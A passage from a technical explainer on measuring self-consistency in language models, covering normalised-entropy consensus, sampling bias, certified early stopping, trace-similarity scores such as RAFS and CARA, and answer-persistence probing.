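where m is the number of classes that actually appeared. Shukla and colleagues use the same form of *normalised-entropy consensus* in their proposed Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which combines it with checks on the trace. The divisor, ln m, is the highest entropy that m classes can have, which they reach when they are equally common. For the example, C is 1 − 1.09/1.39, or about 0.21.

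When the vote is unanimous, there is only one class, so H and ln m are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Shukla and colleagues set m to 2 in this case, which makes the score 1 − 0/ln 2 = 1.

The table compares the measures on the example and on three simpler sets of ten samples.

| Measure | Formula | 6, 2, 1, 1 | All ten the same | 5, 5 | All ten different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading share | n₁/K | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
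| Margin | (n₁ − n₂)/K | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-count score | 1 − m/K | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pairwise win rate | Product of n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ) over all rivals | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Match probability | Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (K(K − 1)) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Entropy, in nats | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.09 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Normalised-entropy consensus | 1 − H/ln m | 0.21 | 1 (special case) | 0 | 0 |

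C is 0 both for a 5-5 split, where the model has narrowed the question down to two answers, and for ten different answers, where it never gave the same answer twice. This happens because C is 0 whenever the observed answers are equally common, however many there are. The margin is also 0 in both cases, but it is only meant to compare the top two answers. Ecologists use the ratio H/ln m to measure how evenly animals are distributed among species, and they treat this *evenness* as separate from the number of species. C is one minus evenness, so it measures how unequal the answer counts are, which is not quite the same as agreement.

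This matters for RAFS because Shukla and colleagues combine its components with a weighted geometric mean, which is close to zero if any component is. A 5-5 split therefore brings the whole score close to zero, just as ten different answers would.

C can also rise when the answers become more scattered. Suppose 90 of 100 samples agree and the other ten all give one rival answer. The entropy is 0.33 and C is 1 − 0.33/0.69, or about 0.53. If those ten samples instead give ten different answers, the entropy rises to 0.56, but the number of classes rises from 2 to 11, which raises the divisor from 0.69 to 2.40 and C to about 0.77. If just one of the ten switches from the rival to a third answer, C rises from 0.53 to 0.67.

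Giving the scattered answers a higher score is defensible, because ten samples that agree on a rival are arguably stronger evidence against the leading answer than ten unrelated answers. The margin also rises, from 0.80 to 0.89. But C isn't consistently higher when there is no strong rival. In Lyu and colleagues' example with ten possible answers, C is 0.67 for the near tie and only 0.22 for the scattered rivals. As Lyu and colleagues point out, entropy and the margin both distinguish these cases, but they rank them in opposite orders. The margin is the better measure for detecting a strong rival.

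### Other ways to normalise entropy

*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the entropy by ln K, where K is the number of samples, and uses the result to decide when a model can stop reasoning early. Venkat and Anjali's original score also uses ln K. This divisor doesn't depend on how many different answers appear, so the score always falls when entropy rises, and a unanimous vote scores 1 without a special case. The choice of divisor has a big effect on small samples. A 4-1 split scores 0.69 with ln K and 0.28 with the logarithm of the number of different answers observed.

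The third possible divisor is the logarithm of the number of answers the question allows, such as ln 4 for a question with four options. The next table shows 1 − H/divisor for all three.

| Counts | K | Divisor: ln m (observed answers) | Divisor: ln K (samples) | Divisor: ln 4 (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50, 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
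| 90, 10 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 90, 9, 1 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 90 and ten single answers | 100 | 0.77 | 0.88 | Not possible |

The main drawback of using ln K is that it makes the score depend on the number of samples. An even split between two answers scores 0.70 with ten samples and 0.85 with a hundred, although the model is no more certain. On a four-option question, a hundred samples divided equally among the options still score 0.70, because they contain only four different answers, far fewer than a hundred.

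Dividing by ln 4 avoids both problems only if every sample falls into one of the four options. Unparsed and off-list answers add classes, so the score can drop below zero. It would be −0.66 if ten samples gave ten different answers. The researcher has to exclude such responses or account for them in the divisor.

Dividing by the log of the size of a fixed answer set works badly when the set is much larger than the number of samples. AIME allows 1,000 answers, so the divisor would be ln 1000, or 6.91. Ten samples that all disagree have an entropy of 2.30, so they would score 0.67. A reasonable compromise is to take the log of the number of samples or the number of allowed answers, whichever is smaller, since there can't be more classes than that. Another option is to skip the rescaling and report the effective number of answers, e^H, which is 2 for a 5-5 split and 10 for ten different answers.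 For the two cases with 90 matching samples, it is 1.4 when the rest all give the same other answer and 1.7 when they all differ.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

The number of options also sets a minimum for the leading share. With four options, the minimum is 0.25, or 0.3 with ten samples, because ten doesn't divide evenly by four. Blind guessing usually gives more than the minimum because some option gets ahead by luck. Ten blind guesses among four equally likely options give an average leading share of about 0.42, compared with about 0.1 on AIME.

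One way to adjust for this is to rescale the leading share so that an even split over all M options scores 0 and a unanimous vote still scores 1:

(leading share − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

After correction for chance, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.47 with four options and 0.56 with ten. The number of options, M, is harder to choose for an open question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) needs a value for M because it compares agreement among wrong answers with a chance level. It sets M to 4 for GPQA-Diamond, but for AIME it uses the average number of different answers that appeared. The AIME scores therefore depend partly on how much the model's answers varied.

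Even with a good value for M, the adjustment only removes the effect of uniform guessing, and models rarely guess uniformly. If a model rules out two of four options and guesses between the others, its leading share is at least 0.5 even though the final choice is a guess. A list of options can also turn different mistakes into the same answer. Suppose three samples make different arithmetic errors and get 41, 43 and 44, none of which is an option, so all three choose the nearest option, 42. They count as agreeing, but on an open question they would be in three separate classes. Scores are therefore safer to compare only between questions with the same answer format.

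## How many samples does a consensus measure need?

A model's answers are sampled at random, so a second set of samples for the same question can give different counts. Every consensus measure is therefore an estimate, and the number of samples it needs depends on its use. Five or ten samples are often enough to choose an answer by voting, but estimating how often the model gives a particular answer to within a few percentage points takes hundreds.

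If an answer is chosen before sampling, its measured share has the same uncertainty as a result in an ordinary opinion poll. When six of ten samples give that answer, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The table shows how this interval and three other quantities change with K. The two middle columns are for a model that gives two answers with equal probability, so their true values are 0.50 and 0.69.

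| K | 95% interval for an observed share of 0.6 | Average leading share, two equal answers | Average entropy, two equal answers | Chance of seeing an answer with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 39% |
| 200 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 87% |

### Why the leading share is too high on average

The leading answer is chosen after the samples are drawn, so part of its lead may be luck. If two answers are equally likely, ten samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one answer gets six or more, and its share of the samples is higher than its true probability of 0.5.

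Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, calculates this bias for questions with two possible answers. The bias is largest when both answers are equally likely. For even K, it then equals half the probability of an exact tie. At K = 10 that is 0.246/2, or 0.12, which gives the 0.62 in the table. The bias is never more than 1/√(2πK), so halving this limit takes four times as many samples. When one answer dominates, the bias almost disappears. At a true split of 90 to 10, ten samples overstate the more common answer's share by less than 0.0001 on average.

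The bias therefore makes close contests between answers look more decided than they are, and makes it hard to compare average shares from studies with different K. The margin has twice the bias here. For two equally likely answers, it averages 0.25, although the true margin is zero.

One remedy is to choose the leading answer from one batch and measure its share in another. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) does this with a pilot batch for each question. The Wilson interval is then valid because the answer was fixed before the second batch. Another option is to use the match probability. Estimating it from pairs of different samples gives an unbiased result for any K ≥ 2. If a sample can also be paired with itself, the estimate is too high by (1 − Σpᵢ²)/K on average, which is 0.05 for two equally likely answers and ten samples.

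### Entropy and the number of answers

Entropy has the opposite bias and comes out too low on average. Chance makes the observed counts more uneven than the true probabilities, and rare answers may not appear at all, so the model's answers look more consistent than they are. The shortfall is approximately (M − 1)/(2K), where M is the number of distinct answers the model can give. The Miller correction adds this amount back, using the number of distinct answers observed, m, in place of the unknown M. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1, it raises the entropy by 3/20, from 1.09 to 1.24.

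This correction works well when nearly all the possible answers have appeared, but it does little about a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a model chooses among 250 answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is 5.52. Ten samples will usually all differ, which gives an estimate of 2.30, and the correction raises that only to 2.75. Such long tails do occur. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) drew up to 1,024 samples per problem from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a set of olympiad-level science problems, and found about 250 distinct answers per problem.

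The class count can only grow as K increases. In the gpt-4.1 data that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* analyses, a batch of 50 samples on AIME contained between 9 and 20 different answers on average, depending on the model and prompt. Pooling the other batches for the same question gave averages of 20 to 69 different wrong answers. A class count is therefore hard to interpret without K. Dividing by K, as the score 1 − m/K does, doesn't fix this, because new answers usually appear more and more slowly, so the score drifts upwards as K grows. When Wang, Song and colleagues varied the number of samples for one 2024 model on GSM8K, the leading share and the pairwise win rate reached their best performance as confidence scores with eight samples, but the class-count score needed more.

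Statisticians have methods for estimating what a sample has missed, many of them developed for counting species. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate, in which the probability that the next sample will give a new answer is the fraction of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If ten samples give four different answers, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/10. This is rough with so few samples, but it shows that they haven't exhausted the model's answers.

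### Ties and changes of leader

Ties are more common when answers are scattered. In the gpt-4.1 data, two or more answers tied for first place in 7.5% of the 50-sample batches on AIME and 0.8% of those on GPQA-Diamond. An odd K rules out ties only if the samples contain no more than two different answers.

Software often breaks ties by a fixed rule without notifying the user. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement* takes the lowest answer, which on AIME favours small numbers, but choosing at random among the tied answers barely changed its results. The tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the leading share or the entropy, but it does affect whether the program grades the leading answer as correct. When measuring accuracy, it is fairer to give a two-way tie half credit if one of the answers is correct, because a random choice would be right half the time. Drawing more samples makes more sense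 if the goal is to choose an answer.

Even without a tie, a second batch of samples may have a different leading answer. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and the rest are scattered, two batches of 50 will have different leading answers roughly a third of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement* reports higher rates for gpt-4.1-mini, whose leading answer differed between two batches of 50 for 40% of 178 GPQA-Diamond questions and 82% of 175 AIME questions.

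Sampling error alone can't explain these figures. On AIME, the leader changed in 78% of the pairs whose first batch had a leading share of at least 0.84. A share of 0.84 in 50 samples has a 95% interval starting at about 0.71. Even if the true probability were that low and a single other answer had all the remaining probability, the chance of a new leader in the next batch would be about 1 in 1,000. On GPQA-Diamond, the leader changed in 17% of the pairs that started with a share of 0.98 or more, which is just as hard to explain by chance.

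A more likely cause is how the data were collected. The samples came from 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody logged the exact version of the model. The two batches in each pair also came from different parts of the collection, one of which had lower accuracy on AIME, though leaving that part out changed the rates only to 41% and 80%. The paper warns that the batches were not repeated runs under identical settings. The result still shows that a near-unanimous vote under one prompt may not hold under a different prompt or different conditions. A confidence interval computed from a single batch doesn't account for that uncertainty.

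### More problems or more samples per problem?

With 10,000 samples in total, a researcher could draw one for each of 10,000 problems or 100 for each of 100 problems. Two analyses lead to very different recommendations because they estimate different things.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe consider an average over problems of something that a single sample can estimate without bias, such as the probability of an answer fixed in advance. With Q problems and n samples for each, the variance of the estimate is

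(σ_B² + σ_W²/n) / Q

where σ_B² is the variance between problems and σ_W² is the variance between samples for the same problem. More samples per problem reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both. If only the total number of samples matters, the best choice is one sample per problem.

For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured fraction of the total variance that lies between problems, ρ, was 0.44 on GSM8K and 0.48 on AIME. At 0.48, fifty samples from one problem give about as much information as two samples from different problems. For a total of 1,000 samples, taking 50 from each of 20 problems gives about five times the standard error of taking one from each of 1,000 problems.

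Extra samples per problem are worthwhile when each new problem adds a cost beyond sampling, such as processing a long prompt. The best number of samples per problem is then n = √((c_p/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where c_p is the cost of adding a problem and c_r is the cost of each sample. If adding a problem costs as much as ten samples and ρ is 0.48, n is about three.

One sample per problem is useless for estimating the average leading share, because the leading share of a single sample is always 1. More samples per problem reduce this upward bias. For questions with two answers, Nowak shows that the expected squared error, including the bias, is at most 1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn), where m is here the number of problems and n the number of samples per problem. The middle term comes from the bias, and only a larger n reduces it. For a fixed total number of samples, the bound is lowest when m and n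 both grow with the square root of that total. For 10,000 samples, the best split is about 63 problems with 160 samples each.

Nowak's bound assumes the worst case, in which the leading answers to every problem are equally likely. Most problems have a clearer leading answer and a much smaller bias, so taking fewer samples on more problems will usually work better. The match probability can be estimated without bias from only two samples per problem, so it suits comparisons of average agreement between models on a small budget.

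The number of problems also limits any test of whether agreement predicts correctness. If the most common answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, the standard error of that accuracy is 4 percentage points, however many samples go into each vote. On a fixed set such as the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, only the number of samples per question can be increased.

### Stopping early

A fixed K wastes samples on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer. The safest way to save samples is to stop when the runner-up can no longer catch up. In a vote of 40, for example, if the first 21 answers agree, the remaining 19 cannot change the winner.

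Other rules leave some risk that more samples would have changed the winner. Ota and colleagues describe two. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) stops when the current leader is likely enough to stay ahead, given the answers so far. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) stops when a recent window of samples has low entropy. Both are designed to save samples without losing accuracy, but neither guarantees a limit on the error rate.

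Checking for a convincing lead after every sample makes it more likely that one will appear by luck than checking once, at a sample size chosen in advance. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) addresses this with the *Martingale Majority Certificate* (MMC), which runs two tests after each sample. One compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the other compares it with all the remaining answers combined.

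Each test works like a series of bets. Before a sample arrives, the program notes the current leader and runner-up and chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1. The first test starts with a score of 1. If the sample matches the leader, the program multiplies the score by 2θ. If it matches the runner-up, the program multiplies the score by 2(1 − θ). Any other answer leaves the score unchanged. With θ = 0.75, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. If the model is equally likely to give either of the two answers, the average factor is 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 1/ε is at most ε, however often anyone checks.

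The second test works the same way, with the remaining answers in place of the runner-up. Sampling stops when both scores reach 1/ε, which is 20 for ε = 0.05. Each factor is at most 2, so even a unanimous vote needs at least five samples. The chance of ever stopping on an answer other than the model's most probable one is guaranteed to be at most ε.

The expected number of samples is roughly 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers. At ε = 0.05, this is about 30 samples for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, but about 420 for 0.4 and 0.3.

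Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500 with small Qwen models, a limit of 100 samples and ε = 0.1. They also tested versions of these models after *test-time training*, which here means reinforcement learning on the test questions that rewards agreement and doesn't use the correct answers.

| Model | Average samples used | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy with all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
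| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.9 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| The same, after test-time training | 67.2 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 86.5 | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| The same, after test-time training | 61.2 | 81.0% | 81.2% |

The rule saved between 14% and 39% of the samples with almost no change in accuracy. Raising ε to 0.4 increased the saving only slightly, to between 18% and 43%. With a limit of ten samples, the rule still used an average of 9.4 or more. It should save more with models whose answers agree more often.

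Early stopping inflates the leading answer's share, because sampling tends to end when the leader is ahead. For example, if a program stops whenever the first three answers agree, a model that gives each of two answers half the time will get a share of 1 in a quarter of runs. Anyone who needs the share as a confidence score should estimate it from fresh samples.

### What the certificate covers

The test against all the remaining answers combined is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.3, the runner-up has 0.05 and many rare answers share the other 0.65. A vote over enough samples will select the leader, but the rare answers combined are more probable than the leader, so the MMC will probably never stop.

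Ota and colleagues avoid this by comparing a chosen answer with each rival separately. Because a common answer may not have appeared yet, their method, CITE, stops only when a lower limit on the chosen answer's probability exceeds an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. At ε = 0.05, the upper limit for unseen answers is about 0.40 after 10 samples and 0.12 after 50. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the most probable answer within 512 samples in 93% of runs, while the MMC did so in at most 0.2% of runs even with 2,048. A drawback is that the user has to choose the answer before sampling starts, for example from a pilot batch.

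Both guarantees assume that the samples are independent, which is reasonable for separate calls with the same prompt. The assumption fails if the samples all continue from one partly written trace. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that a certificate of this type then applies only to the answers that follow from that trace. Such a certificate also can't support a claim about a model's average over many problems. On AIME, the pilot-chosen answer had an average probability of about 0.43 for Claude Haiku 4.5, yet 24% of the problems passed their test for whether an answer has more than half the probability. Those passes may all be right for the individual problems, but they don't show that the model usually favours one answer.

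None of these certificates shows that an answer is correct, because the tests use only the model's own answers. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, the formula predicts that the MMC will certify the wrong answer after about nine samples, compared with 30 for a correct answer with probability 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.2.

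## What is reasoning stability and how is it measured?

Reasoning stability concerns how a model reached an answer and how easily it would have given a different one, whereas consensus measures use only the final answers. Papers use "stability" and "consistency" for at least three quantities, which can differ widely for the same question.

| Quantity | What changes | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
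| Trace similarity | The sample | The reasoning in different traces |
| Answer persistence | How much of one trace the model has written | The answers it gives when stopped at different points |
| Perturbation stability | The wording of the question, or something inserted into the prompt or trace | The answers with and without the change |

In the example of Henry's bike trip, the two traces that reach 25 have low trace similarity because one subtracts both end sections from 60 and the other works out where the stops are. The model could still settle on 25 early in both traces and keep that answer if someone objected.

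### Comparing the claims in two traces

Shukla and colleagues measure trace similarity with *conditional reasoning stability*, a component of RAFS. The measure is conditional because it uses only the traces that end in the leading answer. Traces that end in different answers have to differ somewhere, and the consensus measure already covers that disagreement.

The program splits each trace into claims that each state one fact, and keeps them in order. It puts numbers, units and variable names into a standard form and uses algebra to identify equivalent calculations. For each pair of claims from two traces, a small language model trained to recognise entailment then estimates the probability that each claim entails the other. The distance between claims c and c′ is

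d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

The distance between two paraphrases is near 0. "The second stop is at mile 45" entails "the second stop is after mile 30", but not the reverse, so their distance is about 0.5.

Next, the program pairs claims across the two traces, keeping each trace in order, so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each unpaired claim adds 1 to the total. Dividing the total by the number of claims in the longer trace gives a distance between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a trace of three claims and a trace of two form two pairs, at distances of 0 and 0.1, with one claim unpaired. The distance between the traces is then (0 + 0.1 + 1)/3, or about 0.37.

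Conditional reasoning stability is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of traces. Three traces make three pairs, and if the distances for those pairs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the stability is 0.6. The average does not show that two of these traces are nearly the same and the third differs from both. If only one trace supports the leading answer, the program sets the score to 0 and gives no verdict.

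The order of the claims can greatly affect stability. Suppose one trace for Henry's trip puts the first stop at mile 20, then the second at mile 45, and concludes that they are 25 miles apart. Another trace makes the same three claims but starts with the second stop. Claims must be paired in order, so only two of the three can match. The distance is 2/3 and the stability is 0.33, even though the reasoning is the same.

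The distance is also close to 1 for both contradictory and unrelated claims, because neither claim entails the other. Two valid proofs by different methods can therefore score as badly as two traces that contradict each other.

### How RAFS uses the result

RAFS combines conditional reasoning stability with three other components, each scored from 0 to 1. One is normalised-entropy consensus. Another is *step validity*, for which a verifier model estimates the probability that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The step validity score combines the geometric mean of these probabilities with the lowest one, so a single bad step lowers it a lot.

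*Support for the answer* combines the probability that the trace entails its answer with the result of an editing test. The program changes one important claim in the trace, records how the answer should change, and checks whether a model that reads the edited trace changes its answer that way. *TrAC* (2026) describes a test that needs less computation. It asks for the answer again after the finished trace and compares the new answer with the one the model first returned. In its example, the trace leads to 10, but the model first returned 8, and the second request gives 10.

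The RAFS score is 100 times the weighted geometric mean of the four components. With equal weights, a stability of 0.6 and scores of 0.9 on the other three components give a RAFS of 81. If stability dropped to 0.1, RAFS would fall to 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. Shukla and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they regard every component as necessary, so high scores on three cannot make up for failure on the fourth. This is a good argument for step validity, since an answer with an invalid derivation has no support. The argument is weaker for trace similarity, because two different valid derivations arguably support an answer better than one.

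The main targets are *silent failures*, which are correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. In one example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The model calculates 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained $5 adjustment to get the correct profit of $15. A grader that checks only the final answer marks the response correct.

Shukla and colleagues estimate that computing the full score uses 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single response. The score also requires at least two edits per trace that pass the checks. If each edit has a 55% chance of passing, trying three edits per trace leaves 42.5% of traces with fewer than two that pass, and trying five leaves 13.1%.

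No one has yet shown that RAFS works. The paper specifies a study on GSM8K and MATH with three families of open models and 2,400 annotated responses, but reports no results. One of its hypotheses is that conditional reasoning stability detects poorly supported agreement that answer entropy misses.

### Similar wording and similar methods

A simpler approach is to compare the texts of the traces directly. Şenol and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using vectors from a language model, and averages the similarities. They compared three responses per question from each of seven models. Average similarity ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini had the most similar traces, at 0.93, but was right only 60% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similarity of 0.91 and was right 78% of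 the time. The range of similarity is probably narrow partly because Şenol and colleagues did not rescale BERTScore, which otherwise tends to be high for any two English texts.

Text similarity is also a poor guide to whether two solutions use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 80 pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems. The two independent labels for each pair agreed 80% of the time. The researchers then compared the labels with two measures of distance, one based on two-word sequences and the other on embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a text's meaning. Both measures sometimes put solutions with the same method far apart and solutions with different methods close together.

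Lee and colleagues identified two causes. First, correct solutions share a lot of setup, such as restating the conditions of the problem, whatever method they use. For the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped. Second, harmless rewrites, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, make two solutions look less alike. These rewrites were enough to make solutions with the same method less similar than solutions with different methods.

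*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) measures how much solutions differ in method by comparing summaries of their logical steps. Its examples of different methods for a counting problem include listing cases, counting the complement and using a recurrence relation. Lee and colleagues tested its distance measure and four others on sets of four solutions. All five were good at distinguishing sets with one method from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two methods from three. A language model judge did better on pairs of solutions, agreeing with the human labels 85% of the time, so asking a strong model whether two traces use the same method is probably the best of these options.

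*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) proposes CARA, a measure that compares the reasoning traces of several copies of a model answering the same medical question. For each pair of traces, it matches each step in one with the most similar step in the other, wherever that step appears. Matched steps score −1 if they contradict each other, and otherwise score their embedding similarity. This avoids both problems with the distance in RAFS, because order doesn't matter and contradictions score worse than mere differences. In the paper's main example, three copies correctly recommend atropine for a slow heart rate but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works, so at least two of the accounts must be wrong.

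### Does trace similarity predict correctness?

Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can mislead, since different valid proofs lower it and a shared misconception can raise it. For example, a solution that leaves out the last 15 miles of Henry's trip has only one subtraction, 60 − 20 = 40. Many samples could make that mistake in almost the same words and get a near-perfect stability score.

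Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, make nearly the opposite prediction. They argue that samples based on real knowledge will cite the same mechanism, but that if the samples share an error, there is no common mechanism to cite, so the model makes up a different justification each time.

Both patterns are plausible, and which one dominates may depend on the subject. A common arithmetic mistake has a short derivation that every sample can repeat, while a wrong guess about a drug has to be justified afterwards, which can be done in many ways. Even in arithmetic, a shared wrong answer doesn't imply shared reasoning. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates several lines of flawed reasoning for a student's wrong answer. It checks each one by hiding the answer and asking a model to continue the student's logic without correcting it.

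*Unanimously Wrong* used questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exams. All eight sampled answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. To compare the reasons behind the answers, a model looks at the concluding claim of each reasoning trace and estimates, for each pair of claims, the probability that each one entails the other. The measure is the lower of these two probabilities, averaged over all pairs.

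The published results combine this score with other signals. Across questions where the samples reached agreement, immediately or after further rounds, a combination of 34 features separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.696. It ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The final level of agreement had an AUROC of 0.512. Only some of the 34 features come from the traces, and most of the others describe how the votes changed between rounds, so the result is only weak evidence about trace similarity.

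Earlier evidence points the same way but is also indirect. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that correct predictions tended to come with more certain explanations. Şenol and colleagues report a correlation of 0.573 between trace similarity and accuracy, over 28 combinations of model and benchmark. That shows that more accurate models tend to write more similar traces, or that easier benchmarks lead to them, but not that a given model is more likely to be right on questions where its traces are similar. Their measure also includes traces that end in different answers, so part of the correlation may reflect agreement among the answers.

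Wang and Yang compared ordinary debate between three copies of a model with a structured version, in which each copy has to name a medical fact behind every claim and respond to specific claims by the others. On MedQA, the structured version raised average trace similarity from 0.892 to 0.952, a very large increase relative to the spread between questions. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Making traces more alike therefore doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. This is more reason to doubt that similarity predicts correctness, but similarity that arises without such prompting could still predict it, because a prompt can change the traces without changing what the model knows.

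Wang and Yang also examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar traces after ordinary debate on MedQA. Using automatic rules, they attributed the low similarity to different but compatible reasoning in 23 cases, differences in detail in 12 and terminology in 2. In another 11, a copy adopted the majority answer with no reasoning of its own, and in only 2 did the premises contradict each other. Low similarity was therefore usually harmless when the answer was correct, though debate may have hidden some contradictions.

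Some methods use traces to choose answers without first settling this question. *Semantic Self-Consistency* (2024) weights each vote by how similar its trace is to the others. This favours the most typical line of reasoning, so a correct but unusual solution loses influence. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) samples explanations, gives more weight to those logically consistent with the question, and then calculates how strongly they support each answer. Two different explanations can both add support, so this method is better suited to problems with several valid proofs.

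### Does the answer settle before the trace ends?

Measuring answer persistence requires only one trace. A program stops the trace at various points, adds a short prompt such as "Final Answer:", and records the model's answer. These requests are called *probes*. If the answer stays the same for several probes in a row, the model may have finished reasoning, and stopping there would save tokens.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, measured answer stability in two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. They saved complete traces and probed them afterwards, so the probes could not affect the reasoning. In one set of 684 traces, 679 had three consecutive probes that agreed, and in half of these the first agreement came within the first tenth of the trace. These early answers were right only 27.5% of the time, while the models got 85.2% of the same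 problems right when they finished reasoning.

In one trace, ten probes in a row gave 37, and a rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped the model at token 256. The model went on to reach the correct answer, 46. Such changes are common. In a separate set of 1,500 traces, 736 had probes that agreed at some point on an answer the model later abandoned, and 84.2% of those traces still ended with the correct answer.

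The wording of the probe helps explain the early agreement. Mo and colleagues probed the same points with two different prompts. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third. Neither prompt was noticeably more accurate overall. If the model had already settled on an answer early in the trace, the wording should have mattered much less. An early probe often seems to force the model to give a placeholder answer, and repeating the same probe produces the same one.

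Two annotators labelled 134 cases in which the probes agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 24.6% of them. In another 56.7% it had not yet converged on an answer, and the remaining 18.7% were formatting problems. These cases came from one model with a short token limit and a rule that stopped its reasoning early, so the share of unfinished reasoning may be lower elsewhere.

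Requiring more matching probes reduces the problem but also the savings. The next table shows the results for 3,420 traces. The middle column includes errors only from traces that finished within the token limit.

| Matching probes required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
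| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Stopping after 12 matching probes ended 216 traces on answers that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these, the model would have gone from a wrong answer to the right one, in 16 from right to wrong, and in 45 from one wrong answer to another. Some imbalance is inevitable because most traces end correctly, but the 155 lost corrections still lower accuracy.

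Mo and colleagues then tried 3,520 versions of the rule, varying the number of probes, the required share of matching answers and the timing. They had set three standards in advance, and the strictest required saving at least 10% of tokens while losing at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. No version met any of the three. DEER, a method that stops the reasoning at a natural break if the model is confident in a trial answer, met all of them. At the setting that met the strictest standard, it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 percentage points of accuracy.

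Agreement between probes is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples. Each probe uses the same reasoning as the one before, plus a little more, so an early mistake affects all of them. Separate samples start again from the question, so some may avoid the mistake.

### Changing the question or challenging the model

Perturbation stability measures whether an answer stays the same after a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect it, such as a paraphrase or a new order for the answer options. The changes in the most common answer between batches with different prompts suggest that stability can be low even when a single batch is nearly unanimous. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions. Larger models and models in reasoning mode changed their answers less often, but many answers still changed.

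Şenol and colleagues rewrote each question in three ways: replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, and translating it into French and back. The models' answers stayed correct 61% to 93% of the time. This score uses only questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording. That makes sense for measuring robustness, but the score can't show whether stable answers are more likely to be right, because it leaves out stable wrong answers.

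*SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a challenge to the model's reasoning with early stopping. Whenever the model writes "Wait" in its trace, the program creates two branches. In the neutral branch, the program asks the model to summarise and give its answer. In the adversarial branch, it tells the model that the earlier reasoning was incorrect and asks for a corrected answer. The program draws four short samples from each branch and compares the two sets of answers.

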